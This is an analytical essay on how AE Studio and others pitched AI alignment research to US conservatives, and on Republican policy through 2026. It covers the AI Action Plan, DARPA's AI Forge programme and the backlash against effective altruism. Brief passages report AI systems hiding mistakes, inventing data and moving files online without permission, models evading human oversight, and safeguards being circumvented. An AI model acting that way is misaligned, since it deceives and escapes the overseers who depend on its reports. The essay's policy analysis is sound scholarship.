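Surveys about AI itself give only limited evidence. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". The question combined safety with fairness, so the answers don't show which of the two made Republicans less supportive. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) hypothesised that Republicans would oppose moderation of AI that aims to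 reduce bias but be more accepting of moderation for safety, which matches AE Studio's impression.

Researchers could test this directly and simply by giving Republicans and Democrats the same warning about AI, with and without conservative language and with and without a Republican's name on it, and measuring whose opinions moved and in which direction.

### The conservative case for carbon dividends

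The approach AE Studio had in mind has been tried in climate policy. In February 2017 a group of Republican elder statesmen, including the former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz, published *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends*. They proposed a tax starting at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, with the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments, and the repeal of many climate regulations. The plan used markets and reduced regulation, and its sponsors were clearly Republicans themselves.

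Congress did not enact it, despite its conservative language and credible conservative backers. In July 2018 the House voted 229 to 180 for a resolution that called a carbon tax detrimental to the American economy, and only six Republicans voted against the resolution.

AE Studio had two advantages that Baker and Shultz lacked. It wanted money for research, which imposes no visible cost on any industry, and it reached lawmakers before most of them had a settled opinion, whereas by 2017 the parties had been divided over climate for years. But if alignment turns out to need costly restrictions on AI companies, advocates will be asking Republicans for something much closer to a carbon tax.

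### One essay in two versions

AE Studio adapted its February 2025 essay for two audiences. The LessWrong version was titled *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. Rosenblatt signed the version on the company's own site, which was about "military-grade engineering". Both versions have the same ten research papers and three main policy proposals, but other passages differ.

| Passage | LessWrong | AE Studio's site |
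|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Solar and wind power | The F-16 fighter |
| Example of falling costs | Solar power, from $100 a watt to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable components |
| Model for incentives | Feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for solar power | Defence procurement incentives for cybersecurity |
| What the next breakthroughs offer | Market advantages "completely orthogonal to caring deeply about existential risk" | Economic advantages, "not just an abstract moral high-ground" |
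| How to treat conservatives | As equal partners, "not talking down to them" | As equal partners, "not talking down to us" |

Neither version explains the differences. The change of comparison is harmless, because solar panels and the F-16 illustrate the same claim. The LessWrong text is no more neutral than the other, since clean energy is an example that suits left-leaning readers. It has a footnote about Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city that chose renewable power in 2015 because it was cheaper. The change from "them" to "us" is also fair if Rosenblatt is a conservative. The November post had described its authors as "conservative-leaning voices".

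More importantly, the version on AE Studio's site omits caveats that appeared in footnotes on LessWrong. In one, AE Studio warned that methods like those in the ten papers are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", meaning systems far more capable than people. It added that better capabilities could give models more ways to get around human oversight. In another, it allowed that a global pause in AI development might eventually become plausible. A policymaker who read only the site's version would learn that alignment can pay for itself, but not that AE Studio doubted whether the profitable methods would control the most dangerous systems, a fact that a conservative would need to know as much as anyone else.

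### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism conference

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative, delivered a much harsher message at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. When he shared the text on LessWrong, he wrote that stopping reckless AI development should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue" (geoffreymiller, 2025, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*).

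Miller had found that many people were "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction. He therefore spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. He compared superintelligent systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" and said that industry lobbyists wanted the administration to let "our political enemies" summon demons.

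AE Studio told conservatives that America should lead the AI race with China, while Miller told them that the race would end in disaster and that every country should stop. Both appealed to protecting nation and civilisation. A lawmaker who accepts that alignment is a conservative cause therefore still doesn't know whether to speed up AI development, slow it down or fund research.

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, had expected to admire the talk because he wanted advocates to find common ground with conservatives, but he thought it mostly demonised people associated with AI, including much of the safety community. Miller had said that "rationalists", as many LessWrong readers call themselves, were among the people who treat superintelligence as a new god. Sotala feared that sympathetic listeners would discount the people who had done the most work on technical safety and governance.

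Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough and that moral stigma was the main social power available. He thought technical safety work would not slow reckless development, and said it often served to make AI companies look responsible. In a separate exchange with Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, he largely accepted that the stigma should target people responsible for building superintelligence rather than everyone associated with it.

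In the thread *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, Sotala warned that if Miller presented AI as a liberal project that would hurt conservatives, liberals who had never thought about it might decide to support it. Miller replied that he was trying to avoid this by finding arguments for each constituency. He had spoken to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and he would speak to liberals about economic inequality.

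That explains his choice of topics, but not why he had to call the other side enemies. He also couldn't keep the two audiences apart. The conference posted the talk on YouTube, and *maga populists call for holy war against big tech*, a press report excerpted on LessWrong, described him as calling for a "literal holy war" against AI developers. A liberal who first encountered AI risk through that report would have had little reason to feel invited.

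Sotala also disputed Miller's claim that the big AI companies want users to have their most intimate relationships with AI rather than with other people. He pointed out that several leading chatbots were trained to refuse sexual role-play, and that OpenAI seemed surprised by how attached some users had become to an older model. He made an exception for the companion feature of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and, after another commenter objected, for Meta. He suggested telling conservatives that even liberals had begun to worry about people preferring flattering chatbots to real relationships. That would still appeal to the sanctity of marriage while presenting liberals as allies.

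Another reader asked whether Miller shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, and thought it "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" to talk as if he did. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, and that he didn't object to modest genetic selection. He was criticising atheists who dismissed religious people and enthusiasts who wanted machines to replace humanity. His position is coherent, but a listener who heard him condemn those who had abandoned "the Judeo-Christian tradition" could easily have assumed he was a believer.

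A speaker can appeal honestly to an audience without sharing all of its values. An agnostic can tell Christians that AI threatens something they care about, if the agnostic believes that it does. The appeal becomes manipulative when the speaker asserts something he doesn't believe, fakes a loyalty, or hides a fact that would change the listener's decision. By that standard, Miller's argument about work is legitimate even if he would choose a different one for liberals. Feinberg and Willer's disease argument for health insurance would be manipulative from anyone who thought it false, however well it worked. To check an appeal, the speaker can imagine the other party reading the speech. They may find the emphasis strange, but he should be able to defend every claim to them.

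## Have Republicans responded as the authors expected?

At the end of *Making a conservative case for alignment*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins suggested that people might look back on Trump's return as "the optimal political conditions" for alignment research. Two years later, the federal government has a small research programme on understanding and controlling advanced AI. Many conservatives have come to fear the technology, though mostly for reasons AE Studio hadn't given. Trump, whom AE Studio thought "likely sympathetic to the basic concern", has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

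### Vance in Paris and the Action Plan

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris, the successor to a 2023 British summit on AI safety. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, but about "AI opportunity" (Shivaram, 2025, for NPR). He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

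Vance did add that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window". Hodges (2025) quoted this caveat while praising the speech in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Free-market conservatives welcomed the change of tone. The R Street Institute complained in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that "anti-innovation interest groups" had used earlier summits to try to slow or pause AI. The institute associated safety with delay, as AE Studio had expected Republicans to do.

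Two weeks after the speech, Rosenblatt acknowledged that Vance had changed the subject, but he thought Washington had become much more willing over the previous month to discuss advanced AI. He agreed with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, that trying to halt development would be like "ordering the tides to stop". Some policymakers, he wrote, immediately associated the word "safety" with compliance costs and lost market share, so he wanted advocates to present alignment as a competitive advantage.

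The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, gave AE Studio more encouragement. Most of the plan is about building AI faster, with less regulation and more data centres. But one section begins with the admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (reproduced with comments by the Washington think tank CNAS in *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). AE Studio had opened its briefings for lawmakers with the same point.

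A White House plan recommended a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to research interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (making a system withstand deliberate attack). Breaking Defense pointed out that the plan recommended such actions but did not order them.

The stated reason for the research was that the military can't rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. A reader could support everything in the research section without believing that an AI might escape human control. A commentator objected in Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) that the plan ignored the systems that would be hardest to understand.

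AE Studio had also repeated Dean Ball's hope that Republicans would keep technical research free of unrelated causes. The plan's research section contains none, but other parts of the plan attach Republican causes to AI policy. The White House wanted to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. It also wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept the models free of "top-down ideological bias".

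### What money followed

DARPA is carrying out the recommendation through its AI Forge programme. Its partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in June 2025. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes the research problems, and DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gives the expected size of the awards. The table compares the programme with AE Studio's request.

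| | What AE Studio wanted | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A public and private effort the size of the Manhattan Project | Several awards a year, from $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year |
| Researchers | Many public and private organisations | Teams led by American universities |
| Subjects | A wide range of approaches that few others fund | Interpretability, control and robustness |
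| Who shapes the agenda | Not specified | Government agencies and eight leading AI companies, at a workshop in January 2026 |

Ten awards of $3 million would cost $30 million a year. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the NSF alone is putting $380 million into a network of automated laboratories, another idea in the Action Plan.

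AI Forge has also started slowly. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information that the agency sent to universities in June 2026. But in late August, GovSignals, which hosts a website for the programme, still listed no active projects. Much of the Action Plan was also unfinished. Of its 103 recommendations, the Wilson Center counted seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress. There was too little public information to judge the other 33.

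AI Forge's subject matter is closer to AE Studio's request than the Action Plan's was. DARPA wants researchers to study systems whose learned goals differ from what their operators intended, and to build containment that doesn't assume an AI agent is trustworthy. The NSF lists "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems" among the aims. These are alignment problems, whatever officials call them. The organisers also advertised the programme on LessWrong, in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

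AI Forge's choice of subjects suits the mainstream of the field better than AE Studio. It will fund plenty of the model testing and interpretability work that researchers in the company's survey had favoured. It makes no special provision for neglected approaches, although a university could propose one.

DARPA also justifies the research differently from AE Studio. It says industry underfunds this work because the problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", whereas Rosenblatt had told Washington that alignment was not a net cost. DARPA does hope that early public research will make the work attractive to companies later, as Rosenblatt had also argued. But the government agreed to fund the research without first accepting that alignment is profitable.

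### The fight over state laws

While the White House was preparing its plan, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill. In June 2025 the technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that "even the right is starting to get nervous", under the headline *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

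Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the ban on state AI laws, wanted states to be able to protect children, artists and conservatives from technology companies until Congress passed laws of its own. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had voted for the bill and then said she hadn't known it contained the ban. She objected that the ban violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Seventeen Republican governors also defended the states' power to legislate.

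Greene's remark about future capabilities is the closest of these to AE Studio's argument. The others would apply even if AI never became much more powerful than it was in 2025. Competition with China was mainly an argument for the ban, whose supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. The lopsided vote also exaggerates how many Republicans had changed their minds, since even Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

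The administration kept trying, and in the Action Plan it proposed to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that this could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that the government might challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to take states to court. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states in charge of matters such as zoning and child protection, which had been Blackburn's concern.

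The administration has occasionally restricted AI. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported ways to get around the safeguards on one of its models, the government temporarily limited non-Americans' access to the model. This burdened a leading American company for the sake of security, which is some evidence against AE Studio's prediction that Republicans would refuse any significant alignment tax. But the danger was that foreigners would misuse the model, so the episode doesn't settle the commenter's ten-to-one bet about what Republicans would tolerate to keep AI itself under control.

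### Jobs, faith and the "tech bros"

The National Conservatism conference in September 2025, where Geoffrey Miller gave his talk, was a good test of AE Studio's advice to stress competition with China. Most of the speakers who discussed AI distrusted the industry, and the prospect of Chinese dominance didn't make them trust it more. Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme for a family-policy organisation, said the race with China required Americans to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". He suggested that conservatives work with labour unions, which have long experience of resisting new machines. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, doubted that the people building AI were loyal to the United States.

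Bannon explained his views at greater length in an interview at the end of 2025 for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). He called AI "the central issue of our time" and asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. The interviewer, who helped found an AI company, divided the populists' complaints into material ones about water, electricity and jobs, and spiritual ones about corrupting chatbots and a godlike superintelligence. He thought the water complaint was essentially false and the jobs complaint was serious.

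Bannon also said that developers were "summoning the demon". The interviewer took him to mean the same uncontrollable superintelligence that worries atheists in Silicon Valley. AE Studio was therefore right that a conservative could take the extreme danger seriously. But Bannon came to this view through Christianity, which one LessWrong reader had noticed was missing from the November post.

Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, traces the quarrel to incompatible ideas of what a human being is. Technology investors and social conservatives had joined the same coalition in 2024, and by 2026 Ehrett thought the investors were in charge of it. Saunders (2026), in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, divides the party in a similar way. He puts Bannon, Blackburn, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the side hostile to AI. He puts Vance, Sacks, Elon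 Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel on the friendly side, which has money and direct access to the White House. Saunders thinks most federal AI policy in 2026 came from the friendly side.

The division makes "conservatives" too broad an audience for a single message. Officials who talk about beating China endorsed research on control in the Action Plan, but they opposed most limits on development. The populists were much more willing to impose limits, and they cared more about work, family and the power of technology companies. AE Studio's message suited the officials, who were also the ones who could grant its request for research money.

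Speeches and interviews are imperfect evidence of what persuades people. The conference attracted critics of the industry, and politicians don't always give their real reasons in public. A lawmaker could have been persuaded by a private briefing about China but talked to voters about children. Still, Republicans who resisted AI companies seldom gave the reasons that AE Studio had recommended.

### The attack on effective altruism

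On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he believed its work could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Nicastro (2026) reports in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that Trump responded by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT" and calling AI risk a "HOAX".

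The Pentagon joined in with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) attributes the administration's hostility to fear of falling behind China and of a slowdown that might sink the stock market.

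AE Studio warned in 2024 that the right might dismiss all safety concerns as "woke AI" posturing, which is close to what happened. It was also correct that Musk understood the danger, but it misjudged how much his concern, or Trump's earlier remarks, would matter once leading companies asked for a slowdown. Yet officials could fund alignment research while denouncing the people most closely associated with it. Three months before the slogan, DARPA, which is part of the Pentagon, was inviting universities to study how to keep AI under human control.

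In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine existed before Coxon resigned and became much more common immediately afterward. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, to political groups tied to the AI industry, or to Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded and that funds some of those groups.

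AE Studio said in a footnote to the November 2024 post that Andreessen and people like him could become "supportive funders of alignment efforts". Johnston presents evidence that Andreessen's firm was instead helping to fund opposition to AI regulation.

Johnston opposes the backlash. Because he searched for accounts making these attacks, he can show which were loudest but not how many readers they persuaded. A sudden jump in posts could come from coordination or from many people reacting to the same news. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as corporate hype. He acknowledges that well-funded groups were promoting the case for safety too.

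In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, Rasley complains that Amodei wanted the testing organisation METR to act as a watchdog. He calls METR's staff "globalists" who favour open borders, and repeats a *New York Post* report that overlapping ties between METR and Anthropic created conflicts of interest. He doesn't deny that AI can be dangerous, and begins the article with OpenAI's admission that its systems hid mistakes, invented data and moved files onto the internet without permission.

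The conflict of interest is worth investigating, because a company shouldn't be able to choose a friendly inspector. The staff's views on immigration help explain why conservatives didn't trust the results in advance, though they aren't evidence of whether the tests are accurate. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and AE Studio's own sample was even more lopsided. Rasley said he would be much less sceptical of a model whose highest values included the Ten Commandments and the US Constitution. Like the conservative commenter on the November post, he wanted to know whose values an aligned AI would have.

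Other conservatives rejected the administration's position. Nicastro, writing in *The American Conservative*, wanted political limits on AI and identified "beat China" as the White House's main reason for refusing them. The day after Trump's posts, Bannon appeared at a rally in Washington with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. AE Studio had argued that an American victory would be worthless if nobody could control the winning system. By September 2026 the administration was citing the race with China without that condition.

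### What Republican voters think

Public opinion seems to have moved away from the White House, but there is little evidence about Republican voters. In a *Politico* poll from September 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini don't give the result by party, so almost all Republicans could be in the other 37%, although the populist revolt makes that unlikely.

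Trump voters in Republican states oppose rapid AI development, according to an Institute for Family Studies article that Ehrett cites. The institute campaigns on the issue, so a neutral pollster's result would be stronger evidence. Saunders adds that people may dislike AI without basing their vote on it. In the Pew Research Center polling he cites, AI ranked well below inflation, immigration, healthcare, abortion and crime as a priority. The events of September may have changed this. Johnston reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that the issue had gained more public attention in one week than in the previous year.

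A poll that asked Republicans the same question before and after Trump called AI risk a hoax could show whether they followed him. Experiments on party labels suggest that many would, but the 2025 Senate vote and the hostility at the National Conservatism conference suggest that many others would not.

### AE Studio's part in it

AE Studio kept lobbying after 2024. The company says it works with senior figures in Congress, the White House and the defence agencies, and describes alignment as a national asset because the military needs AI it can trust. It still appeals to competition with China, and its list of articles and media coverage includes *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* in the *Wall Street Journal*. It has also added some appeals to culture and religion. A *New York Post* article on the list presents Trump's "war on 'woke AI'" as only the first step before a fight against the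 "monster" inside the models, and one in the Jewish newspaper *The Forward* is about whether Judaism might help keep AI from killing everyone.

The best case that the proposal influenced Republicans rests on the White House's AI Action Plan. In February 2025 Rosenblatt proposed a DARPA-style programme for neglected alignment research, and five months later the White House recommended a DARPA programme on interpretability and control. AE Studio had been talking to officials throughout.

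There are other good explanations. DARPA had funded research on explaining AI decisions since 2017, so it was an obvious choice. Dean Ball, whose ideas AE Studio had cited in November 2024, worked at the White House in 2025 and helped to draft the plan. If the research section came from him, AE Studio and the administration may have been listening to the same person. Rosenblatt himself credited Washington's new interest mostly to two events in January 2025, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek and the announcement of Stargate, a huge American data-centre project.

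DARPA attributes AI Forge's research agenda to its January 2026 workshop, the Action Plan, and conversations with the people who wrote the plan. Any of them might have heard AE Studio's pitch, but a meeting alone wouldn't show that the pitch changed what they wrote.

The company can't take credit for the populist revolt either, since Blackburn and Bannon had their own reasons. There is also no evidence that the company caused the polarisation one commenter feared would follow any mention of party. The officials who attacked AI safety in September 2026 were responding to Coxon and Amodei, and they blamed effective altruism.
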